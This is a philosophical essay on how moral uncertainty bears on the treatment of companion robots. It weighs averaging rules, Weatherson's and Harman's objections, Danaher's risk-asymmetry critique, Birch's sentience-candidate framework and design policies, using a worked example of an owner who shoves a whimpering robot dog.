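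Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, defends uncertaintism but agrees that this rule is inadequate. To work out what to do when you are unsure, you need to know how wrong each act might be and what reasons there are for it, not just that it might be wrong. The averaging rule uses this information. It also avoids the contradiction, because Martha can be unsure whether eating steak is *objectively* wrong and still be sure what she ought to do given her doubt.

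Sepielli replies that a cautious person can be motivated by concern for the cow rather than by a concern with wrongness. If Martha has a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters, she may care about the cow's suffering to some degree, though less than she would if she were certain. If someone asked why she ordered the tofu, she would probably say, "If the cow's interests matter, I'd be doing something very wrong." She may mention wrongness only because "for the cow's sake" would suggest that she was sure. Sepielli points out that Smith also thinks uncertain moral judgements can motivate us in this way.

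This seems right about the robot. An owner who half suspects that her robot can be hurt might step around it, and she would surely be thinking about the robot rather than about morality.

Sepielli also doubts that concern for rightness would be so bad. It would be strange as one's only motive, but someone could care directly about people and animals when she was sure what mattered, and aim at doing right when she wasn't. Her motives would hardly be better if she ignored her doubts and simply picked an option. And even a bad motive for following a rule doesn't make the rule false. A man who visits his sick aunt only because he wants her money still ought to visit her. *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* also rejects the fetishism objection, arguing that even if acts deserve moral credit only when they respond to moral reasons, caution can be an appropriate response to moral doubt.

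The man outside the gallery remains a problem for anyone who treats all doubt alike. If he thinks his colleague's view has a real chance of being right and he has nothing else to do, the averaging rule implies that he should go in. Perhaps he should, but it would be odd to call him irrational for walking home. Weatherson's objection is stronger when applied to him than to Martha, because nobody else could be harmed if he were wrong.

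### Is factual doubt special?

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden says that what one *subjectively* ought to do depends on one's factual beliefs, while what one *super-subjectively* ought to do would also depend on one's moral doubts. He tentatively suggests that the super-subjective "ought" is of no use in moral theory. "MITE", short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is his name for the averaging rule.

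Part of his case is that the rule doesn't work. Suppose someone is certain that happiness is all that matters, but unsure whether to go by the total or the average. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If she scores one view by total happiness and the other by average happiness, the gain on the first view is 12 billion times the loss on the second. Under the rule, she should then go ahead unless she thinks the odds are more than 12 billion to one that the average is what matters. She could multiply the second view's scores by some large number, but neither view provides a basis for choosing that number.

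This is a serious objection to averaging over views that share no scale, but it doesn't show that moral doubt is irrelevant when the views share one, as the neighbour's views about robots do.

Hedden also argues that our reasons for wanting a theory of factual doubt don't carry over to moral doubt. There are some facts no one can know, and people who are blamelessly ignorant of them have an excuse, but moral truths are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

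The point about access would also imply that an engineer can ignore doubts about her arithmetic, since the answer to a long calculation is accessible in principle too. But she shouldn't open the bridge while she is unsure, even if she could find any mistake with another month's work. If ethics is as hard as Harman says, the owner may be in much the same position about robots.

Defenders of caution can also appeal to the case of Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubt about eating chicken is factual or moral. They can argue that she shouldn't have to find out before deciding whether to eat it. Moller suggests something related in *‘Moral risks’ and those annoying reasonable doubts*, which is that even if you have considered every argument against an act and concluded that they all fail, you may still have to consider the risk that you have made a deep moral mistake.

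Weatherson discusses Moller's example of a medical school dean who has to choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. He chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. His choice seems appalling because he ignored a moral risk.

Weatherson offers a different explanation. The four members may know something about what plan A would do to people, in which case the dean is ignoring an ordinary risk of harm. To test moral doubt on its own, we have to suppose everyone agrees about what both plans would do, and the four object only because they accept Kant's theory and plan A conflicts with it. Weatherson thinks the dean needn't care about their objection at all. Going ahead is less shocking in this version, but someone who took Kant's theory seriously might still expect him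 to put up with a little paperwork, so the example doesn't settle whether moral doubt matters on its own.

Sepielli's main reason for accepting uncertaintism is that people need some guidance when they are unsure about morality. "Do whatever is actually right" doesn't help the owner if she doesn't know what is right. Weatherson replies that uncertaintists face the same problem, because people can also be unsure how to deal with moral doubt. Here is a version of his example, in which a woman divides her credence among three theories and an act is permissible on a theory if it scores 0 or more:

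| Act | Theory 1 (credence 0.5) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Theory 3 (credence 0.4) | Chance that it is permissible | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| Q | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| R | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

If she should do what is most likely to be permissible, she should choose P, but if she should go by the average, she should choose R. She can't decide between these rules, so she chooses Q, which neither recommends, to avoid the act that each ranks last. Anyone who says she has chosen badly is judging her by a standard that she has honestly considered and doesn't accept. Weatherson thinks that whichever theory we use, we will have to judge people this way at some point, so we may as well judge her by what really matters.

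No rule can guide someone who doubts every rule, but a rule can be useful without helping everybody. A doctor who has some doubts about the best way to choose between risky treatments will still do better with a sensible method than with the instruction to prescribe whatever will in fact work.

### The duty, the choice and the blame

Harman argues from what people ought to do to whether we can blame them. Moral doubt could weaken a duty, affect which choice is rational, or reduce the blame for a wrong choice, and it might do one of these without the others.

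The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks doubt about morality can change what one ought to do. In his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*, he argues that our moral obligations depend on our evidence, including our evidence about what is valuable. On a view like his, good evidence against a moral argument could weaken the duty it supports, but losing confidence for no good reason could not.

Harman replies to views of this kind that Max would still be to blame for the murders even if people he had every reason to trust had taught him his morality, so that his evidence supported it. She adds that someone can be to blame even for a belief that her evidence supports. For example, a sister might be to blame for believing that her brother committed a serious crime if the evidence only just supports that belief and she owes him the benefit of the doubt.

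This reply works only if evidence could justify Max in being certain that he should kill innocent people. Harman assumes for the sake of argument that it could, though she has elsewhere entertained the view that it couldn't. A defender of evidence-relative duties could adopt that view and say that Max's evidence never supported killing anyone, but that our evidence about robots does leave reasonable people unsure. This looks like the best answer to Harman, though the defender would still have to explain why people we trust can teach us so much but can't teach us that we should murder for them.

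One can also resist her argument by saying that moral doubt affects what it is *rational* to do. Tarsney takes this approach and holds that practical rationality derives from a person's beliefs about the value of their options. Max might then be acting rationally, given his beliefs, and still be to blame for murder.

Harman doubts that even rationality depends only on what a person believes she should do. In her example, Mary trusts a bad way of reasoning and sees that it leads to a certain conclusion. Mary shouldn't accept the conclusion, even given her trust in the reasoning. But Harman also considers George, who reasons well until someone he respects tells him that his reasoning is bad. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is true. It seems plausible that he should now be slightly less confident in his conclusion. Harman doesn't deny this, and says only that morality may work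 differently. But if George's doubts should affect what he believes, it would be surprising if the owner's doubts about a moral argument had no bearing on what it is rational for her to do.

Both sides can agree that being unsure is a poor excuse for acting wrongly if you had another option that you knew was permissible, even if you thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that the act was wrong. They disagree about whether to blame people who are certain that they are acting permissibly. Zimmerman, among others, has argued that moral ignorance or false moral belief can excuse wrongdoing.

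Weatherson compares two people who make mistakes. Hannah takes her spouse out for an anniversary dinner, and the food makes her spouse very ill, though she had no reason to expect this. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely believes that a father should do this. When they realise their mistakes, Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse, but Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed. Perhaps the attitudes of his time give him some excuse, but unlike Hannah, he needs one because he did something wrong.

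Factual ignorance doesn't always excuse people either. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who left her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She missed the method for resuscitating infants, and a baby later died because she used the method for adults. Some philosophers would blame her only for leaving the class, but Goodrich thinks she is also partly to blame for failing to save the baby. Similarly, an owner who refused to read a leaflet explaining that her robot feels pain couldn't defend herself by saying she hadn't known.

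Doubt can also count against someone who does nothing wrong. Suppose the owner is almost sure that shoving the robot is wrong, shoves it anyway to reach the kettle sooner, and it turns out that robots don't matter. Weatherson would call her a hypocrite. Someone who does what she believes is wrong for such a trivial gain has a bad character, even if her belief is mistaken.

### Which doubts about robots count?

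The indirect argument has one factual premise and one moral premise. The factual premise is that regularly mistreating a robot makes people more likely to mistreat each other. The owner's doubt about it is like Barbara's doubt about the cleaner, since in both cases other people might get hurt. Harman and Weatherson agree that a risk of harm matters, and they can accept that a smaller risk usually matters less. So even someone who thinks moral doubt is irrelevant can say that the owner's evidence-relative duty is weaker because her credence in the factual premise is only 0.4.

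The other premise is that we ought to avoid things that make us more likely to treat people badly. Someone might doubt this because she thinks we owe people only good treatment, so a person who becomes callous but always controls herself has wronged nobody. This doubt is about morality, and the two sides disagree about whether such doubt changes what one ought to do.

Suppose the duty would have a weight of 50 for someone who was certain of both premises. The owner has a credence of 0.4 in the factual premise and 0.95 in the moral one, and her neighbour has the opposite doubts. If factual doubt weakens a duty in proportion, and we ignore any other grounds for the duty, its strength is as follows:

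| Person | If moral doubt counts too | If only factual doubt counts and the moral premise is true | If only factual doubt counts and the moral premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 19 | 47.5 | 0 |

If the moral premise is true, the dispute makes almost no difference to the owner but a great difference to the neighbour. The averaging rule gives him the same duty as her, though he is nearly certain that mistreating robots would make him treat people worse. Harman would say that if we ought to avoid treating people worse, the neighbour's doubts about that don't reduce his duty. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help him tell whether his duty has a strength of 47.5 or none at all.

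Weatherson does accept that we can have a reason to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free-riding on other people's efforts. The neighbour could presumably also have a reason not to shove a whimpering robot because it might be callous. Weatherson thinks such reasons are often easy to outweigh. Sepielli replies that some are not, since an act might also be something close to murder.

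Doubts about the robot's moral status can be factual or moral. The owner gave a 0.2 chance that her robot can suffer, while her neighbour gave a 0.2 chance that a machine's suffering matters. Weatherson treats a hesitant meat-eater's doubts as moral, because she knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only how much the cow matters. But he concedes that his argument does not apply to someone who thinks that it is wrong to kill anything with a soul and that cows may have souls. If she eats meat anyway, he accepts that she is acting immorally. Whether a robot can suffer is the same sort of question, so on Weatherson's view the owner should take her 0.2 seriously, but the neighbour's 0.2 wouldn't count. Harman would say that if a machine's suffering does matter, the neighbour has the full duty and is to blame for shoving something he knows to be in pain.

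Some doubts about robots are neither moral nor open to experiment. A robot's owner could have a complete diagram of its circuits and still wonder whether anything made of silicon can feel. For Harman, this doubt can affect what she ought to do, because it isn't about morality. It is less clear what Hedden should say. If moral doubt is irrelevant because reflection could in principle settle moral questions, then doubt about consciousness would be irrelevant for the same reason, provided reflection could settle that too. But the owner is worried about hurting the robot, and it would be very strange to tell her to ignore the worry because a good enough philosopher could resolve it.

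The owner may also hear a doubt from someone else without the reasons for it. Harman imagines a woman who doesn't know what the red button in front of her does. An adviser tells her only that pressing it is probably required but has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong. She and the adviser both have sound moral views, so the warning is evidence that the button might kill or seriously harm someone, and she shouldn't press it.

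Suppose a friend who builds robots tells a robot's owner that there is a 10 per cent chance that wiping its memory would be gravely wrong. If the friend has sound moral views and is worried about something in the circuits, even Harman would want the owner to be careful. If the friend has only been reading a theory on which people can wrong machines that feel nothing, Harman would say that the warning itself gives the owner no reason to leave the memory alone. The owner should therefore ask what the warning is based on before she wipes the memory.

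## What should someone unsure about companion robots do?

Suppose a robot dog stops in front of the kettle every morning and whimpers when its owner shoves it aside with her foot. She has begun to wonder whether she should stop shoving it. Averaging, My Favourite Theory and the other rules account for her doubts in very different ways, but she may reach the same decision whichever rule she follows.

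### One habit under several rules

All the figures in this example are invented. The owner has a credence of 0.05 in ethical behaviourism, the view that we ought to treat a robot that behaves like a dog the way we would treat a dog. If that view is true, her habit is a wrong of weight 100. She also thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the habit will make her treat people worse, which would be a wrong of weight 10. She treats the two possibilities as independent.

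If she averages, her duty to stop has a strength of 0.05 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 9.

Under My Favourite Theory, she follows the moral view she finds most credible, and on that view behaviourism is false. But the rule applies only to moral doubt, so she still has to allow for the risk to other people, which counts for 4. Ignoring any possibility with a probability below 0.1 also gives 4, because this excludes behaviourism but not the risk to people.

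Harman and Weatherson think moral doubt usually makes no difference to what she ought to do. If her doubt about behaviourism is moral, they would say her duty has a strength of 4 if behaviourism is false and 104 if it is true. But some of her doubt may be about whether a whimper is good evidence of pain. They would let that part affect the strength of her duty, and if all her doubt were of that kind, they could accept the figure of 9.

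Suppose stepping round the robot is a nuisance of weight 3, or of weight 6 on a day when her knee hurts.

| Rule | Strength of the duty | Must she stop at a cost of 3? | At a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging with caution (squaring the chance of doing better) | About 16 | Yes | Yes |
| My Favourite Theory | 4 | Yes | No |
| Cutoff at 0.1, with larger risks discounted | 4 | Yes | No |
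| Cutoff at 0.1, with larger risks counted in full | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Moral doubt is irrelevant, behaviourism is false | 4 | Yes | No |
| Moral doubt is irrelevant, behaviourism is true | 104 | Yes | Yes |

Most of the casuists would have been more lenient than any of these. The chance that at least one of the two possible wrongs is real is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.43. That is below one half, so a probabiliorist who applied the rule to both doubts would let her keep shoving the robot even if stopping were no trouble.

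The agreement at a cost of 3 depends on the 0.4 figure, for which she has no direct evidence. If she put the chance at 0.2, each 4 in the table would fall to 2, and those rules would no longer require her to step round the robot.

The verdict is just as sensitive to her exact credence when the harm to her knee is 6. Averaging then requires her to stop only if her credence in behaviourism is above 0.02. That threshold is too close to her credence of 0.05 for her to be very sure that even averaging requires her to hurt her knee.

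She may not have to decide which rule is correct. If she can shut the kitchen door while she makes the tea, at a burden of 1, she should do so under every rule in the table, even if she lowers the 0.4 to 0.2. Looking for an easier way to leave the robot alone is likely to help her more than choosing between the rules.

### When kindness to robots costs people something

The only cost so far has been the owner's own inconvenience. Joanna Bryson's worry was that kindness to robots takes something from other people. Danaher tries to take such costs into account, starting from an argument that other philosophers have used about animals and fetuses. Applied to the owner's habit, it has six steps:

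1. She can go on shoving the robot or stop, and she isn't sure whether going on is morally acceptable.
2. To know that, she would have to know whether the robot has moral status, and she doesn't.
3. If it has moral status, going on is clearly unacceptable and stopping is acceptable.
4. If it has no moral status, both are acceptable, and going on has at most minimal benefits.
5. She ought to minimise expected moral costs, at least when those costs are obvious.
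6. So she ought to stop.

This is a *risk asymmetry argument*, which relies on one possible mistake being much worse than the other. According to Danaher, Erica Neely makes this kind of argument about robots and Jeff Sebo makes it about animals. If we wrongly exclude a being from moral concern, we may treat it cruelly for as long as it exists, as many societies did when they denied moral status to slaves and women. We seem to lose very little by wrongly including a robot. Nicholas Agar also uses the argument, but only for people whose doubts are serious.

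Danaher thinks we may lose more than this suggests, so he mainly objects to the fourth step. Time, attention and money that go to a robot can't go to anybody else. Danaher has two children and would like to believe that compassion grows with use, as parents say their love does when they have a second child. But he points out that even if his love has grown, he has no more hours in the day, and his first child now gets fewer of them.

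He also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, in which about 1,000 Americans placed family, strangers, parrots, rainforests and so on nearer to or further from the centre of their moral concern. About a third placed animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised groups of people. Participants who favoured nature had the same total amount of concern as those who favoured humans, as if everybody had a fixed amount to share out.

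Danaher admits that this is one study with an unrepresentative sample. It also wasn't about robots, and it recorded what people said they cared about, not what they did. Somebody could rank a rainforest above prisoners and still do as much for prisoners as anyone else. The study is some evidence that concern for robots could come at people's expense, though not strong evidence.

How much this matters depends on what the owner might do for the robot. Danaher assumes the question is whether to give robots a fairly high moral status, including a right to exist, and says his case is much less persuasive if the status is low. Suppose the owner considers treating her robot almost as a member of the family, never switching it off and paying for every repair. If behaviourism is true, this does a further 100 units of good. If behaviourism is false, this does 20 units of harm by taking care away from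 people who needed it. With a credence of 0.05 in behaviourism, she would on average do 0.05 × 100, or 5, units of good and 0.95 × 20, or 19, units of harm. She shouldn't do it unless her credence is above about 0.17.

Stepping around the robot places almost no burden on anyone. Even if that burden had a weight of 1, her duty to stop shoving the robot would fall only from 9 to about 8. So she can agree with Danaher that we shouldn't give robots extensive rights and still think she ought to stop.

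Danaher adds that we can avoid wronging robots by not building any whose moral status is in doubt. We can't do this with animals, which already exist. He accepts that it may be hard to stop people from building such robots. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA might be sentient, and lost his job after critics said it had fooled him. Eric Schwitzgebel expects a catastrophe whatever we do, because we will either give moral status to huge numbers of machines that don't deserve it or deny it to huge numbers that do. Danaher finds this too fatalistic, and thinks the risk of such a catastrophe is an even stronger reason to build fewer of these machines.

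That is good advice for manufacturers, but it isn't a reason to exclude robots that already exist, such as the one in the owner's kitchen. Danaher concludes that we should err on the side of excluding robots from moral concern "or, more properly, against the creation of such beings in the first place". These are different conclusions, and our ability to choose whether to build robots supports only the second.

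### Robots as friends

Danaher is more open to robots as friends. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on pleasure, usefulness and good character. A robot can be pleasant and useful company, but it is unclear whether it can form a friendship of character, in which each friend cares about the other for the other's own sake.

If Li Wei, the widower in Jecker's example, takes a robot for a friend and is wrong, he may have wasted time he could have spent with people. The psychologist Robin Dunbar claims that nobody can keep up more than about 150 friendships. Other researchers dispute the figure, but such a limit hardly matters to someone with few friends. A more serious risk is that the company behind the robot will use it to spy on Li Wei or influence him. Danaher thinks regulation could reduce this risk.

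If Li Wei turns the robot away and it could have been a real friend, he loses the friendship and perhaps its other benefits, since people with more friends tend to live longer and have better mental and physical health. In a 2018 survey, about one in five people in the United States and Britain said they were lonely most of the time. There is some evidence that lonely people are the most inclined to see minds in animals and machines, so the people who would befriend a robot may have the fewest human friends to neglect.

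Danaher concludes that the case for accepting robots as friends is slightly stronger than the case against, but even that may overstate its strength. The evidence that friendship promotes long life and good health comes from friendships between people, and nobody has shown that friendship with a robot has the same effects. Still, Li Wei can enjoy the robot's company and get many of the benefits without mistakenly believing that it cares about him.

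Danaher recognises that his two conclusions conflict, because a robot good enough to be a friend would probably also have uncertain moral status. He isn't sure which conclusion should take priority. On the whole, he would put people first and do more to help the lonely make human friends.

### The harm of asking

The owner has been asking whether her robot has moral status, but asking can itself be wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel find it troubling to demand that something that seems like a person prove its moral status, since we don't ordinarily demand this of anyone. For example, it would be wrong for a dinner guest to ask his host for evidence that her mother, who has dementia, is still a person.

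Elder (2020), in *How could you even ask that?*, argues that such questions are sometimes unfair and sometimes reasonable. If a friend has given you evasive answers, you can fairly question his honesty, and it would be manipulative of him to act hurt. But if you questioned everything he said, you couldn't have a conversation, let alone a friendship. With robots, refusing to ask could leave us vulnerable to manufacturers who profit from our affection. Elder also mentions hackers and the danger that people will blame a robot for what its makers or operators did.

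Elder's solution draws on Confucian ethics, in which a role can deserve respect even when whoever fills it falls short. The legendary king Shun had parents who repeatedly tried to kill him. He protected himself from them, and he married without asking their permission because he knew they would refuse out of spite, which would make him resent them. But he still treated them as his parents. In the same way, Elder thinks, we can respect a robot's role as a companion or carer without believing it is a person.

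Confucian thinkers also defended funerals without relying on an afterlife. A corpse feels nothing, but it looks like the person who died, and the rituals help mourners keep their affection and respect when the body might disgust them. American soldiers have held funerals for robots that worked alongside them. Elder thinks these funerals make sense for similar reasons, though they make no difference to the robot.

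Elder rejects the idea that we can do wrong only by harming something that can feel the harm. It is wrong to mutilate a corpse, or to humiliate a child who is too young to understand. These are good counterexamples, but they may not support much of a duty to robots. A corpse used to be someone, and the child will grow up. A robot dog that feels nothing has never been someone and may never become someone, so any wrong in shoving it would have to come from its role or the effect on people.

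The effect on people could still be important. Elder notes that rudeness affects bystanders as well as its target, and mentions a columnist who won't date men who yell at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Elder also argues that being kind to a robot only as practice for being kind to people may not work, because kindness involves responding to someone directly, and a person who treats the robot as a training tool isn't practising that. If so, the indirect argument may give the owner a reason to be gentle, but she does better not to think about that reason at the time.

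Someone unsure whether her robot can suffer can still look into it. Reading an article about the question insults nobody. But if Li Wei's daughter kept telling him at dinner that his robot friend was only a machine, she could be unkind to her father even if she was right. If robots matter morally, openly demanding that they prove it may also wrong them, but investigating quietly seems a small risk compared with shoving them for years.

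### Precautions without multiplication

Every strength in the table depends on figures the owner could hardly defend. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a framework for public policy whose main principles don't require multiplying possible suffering by a probability.

Birch begins with Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful her treatment had been, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Birch concludes that we should never simply presume that a being feels nothing when it could realistically be sentient.

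*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) recommends asking whether a being is a *sentience candidate*, an *investigation priority* or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. Under this framework, a being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions against them. A being that falls short of this is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

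On Birch's view, adult insects and all adult vertebrates are sentience candidates, while nematode worms are only investigation priorities. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Birch would leave that judgement to informed and inclusive democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels. A panel would debate whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat other cases.

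Whimpering wouldn't make the robot a sentience candidate. Birch warns that an AI system or its designer may learn what people regard as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. He says we should discount any sign we have reason to think arose this way. That includes a whimper the designers programmed and, it seems, one the robot learned because people shove it less when it whimpers. Birch would look instead for signs deeper in the system. According to one theory, for example, conscious experience depends on a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain. If an AI system had learned to recreate something like this without anyone building it in, he would count the system as a candidate.

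This approach lets people agree on precautions even when they would never agree on a credence. Almost everyone could accept that it is worth stunning a crab before boiling it, whether they think it is 30 or 90 per cent likely to feel pain.

But probability still matters in two places. Someone has to decide when a possibility is realistic, which is a kind of threshold, though less exact than 0.1. And a panel that thinks a candidate is almost certainly sentient will presumably accept more burdensome precautions than one that thinks it only might be. Birch requires precautions to be proportionate to the *risks*, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge a risk without some idea of how likely it is.

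In a commentary on the book, Zuradzki asks Birch to better justify giving priority to avoiding the mistake of treating sentient beings as if they felt nothing. Birch needs a better justification because, as Danaher's point suggests, the opposite mistake could waste attention and resources. Zuradzki also wants a clearer distinction between competing kinds of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies, as in the earlier choice between saving one dog and saving five robots from a fire.

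Birch wrote the framework for policymakers, but its duty not to cause gratuitous suffering applies to the owner as well. Gratuitous suffering includes suffering caused by recklessness or negligence, but not suffering that happens in the course of a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it. If her robot were a sentience candidate, the duty would allow her to kick it off the stairs to save her father, but not to shove it every morning when she could shut the door instead.

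### Robots that raise fewer doubts

Susan Anderson's "any chance" version of the indirect argument is much more cautious than Birch's framework. It would require the owner to stop whether the cost was 3, 6 or 600, because the duty doesn't depend on how large the chance of harm to people is or how much trouble it takes to remove that chance.

The principle that any chance of harm to people is enough to create a duty also seems to require incompatible things. Shoving robots might make people crueller to each other. But if people's concern is as limited as Rottman's study suggests, respecting robots might make them neglect each other. We would then have to both require respect for robots and discourage it.

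Flattery thinks that anyone as cautious as Anderson should apply that caution before the robots are made. If lifelike robots are dangerous because mistreating them might make us worse, we can avoid most of the danger by making fewer of them. It would be odd to introduce a new risk to people and then pass laws protecting its source. Such laws would also be contentious, since they would stop people from smashing robots they own. He therefore proposes that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will interact with.

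This is stricter than being honest with customers. Margaret Boden and colleagues have proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. A robot dog with a clear panel showing its circuits might satisfy them, but not Flattery, because people who know that a robot feels nothing still react to its whimper. However, he doesn't object to robot vacuum cleaners. People can choose to treat almost anything as a pet, including a rock, and he is concerned with reactions they can't help.

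He accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh the principle. A robot may need some lifelike features to do useful work in healthcare, and a few robots might improve their users' characters.

Flattery can recommend removing the whimper because he assumes in his argument that robots feel nothing. Removing it is riskier for the owner, who isn't certain of this. If her robot did feel pain, it would still feel it without the whimper, and she would be less likely to notice.

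*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two policies Schwitzgebel has proposed that take this possibility into account. The *design policy of the excluded middle* is to avoid, as far as possible, making AI systems whose moral standing is radically unclear, and instead to make systems that are clearly not conscious or that clearly deserve moral consideration. The *emotional alignment design policy* is to make systems that draw emotional reactions appropriate to their capacities and moral standing. For example, a robot should whimper when someone shoves it if it feels pain, but not if it feels nothing.

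These policies are most useful when we already know a good deal about the robot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says there may be no clean transition from clearly non-conscious systems to clearly sentient ones. It adds that designers can't match people's emotions to a system's moral standing unless they can assess that standing with reasonable confidence. When they can't, it recommends avoiding interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience from humanlike behaviour or from a system's statements about itself.

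That seems right for robots like the owner's, if the manufacturer knows that the whimper is only a recording that plays when a sensor detects a knock. Such a whimper is almost no evidence of pain, but it draws nearly as much sympathy as a real dog's would. The manufacturer could replace it with a plain beep, which would still tell the owner that she had knocked into something. If a whimper developed without anyone designing it, the manufacturer should find out why before removing it.

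Unlike the owner, someone who hasn't bought a robot yet can still choose a model that doesn't imitate distress. That is the better choice if it is as good company as one that does. Li Wei wants someone to talk to, so his friendbot would need to be fairly lifelike, but it could chat and play cards with him without begging him not to switch it off at night.
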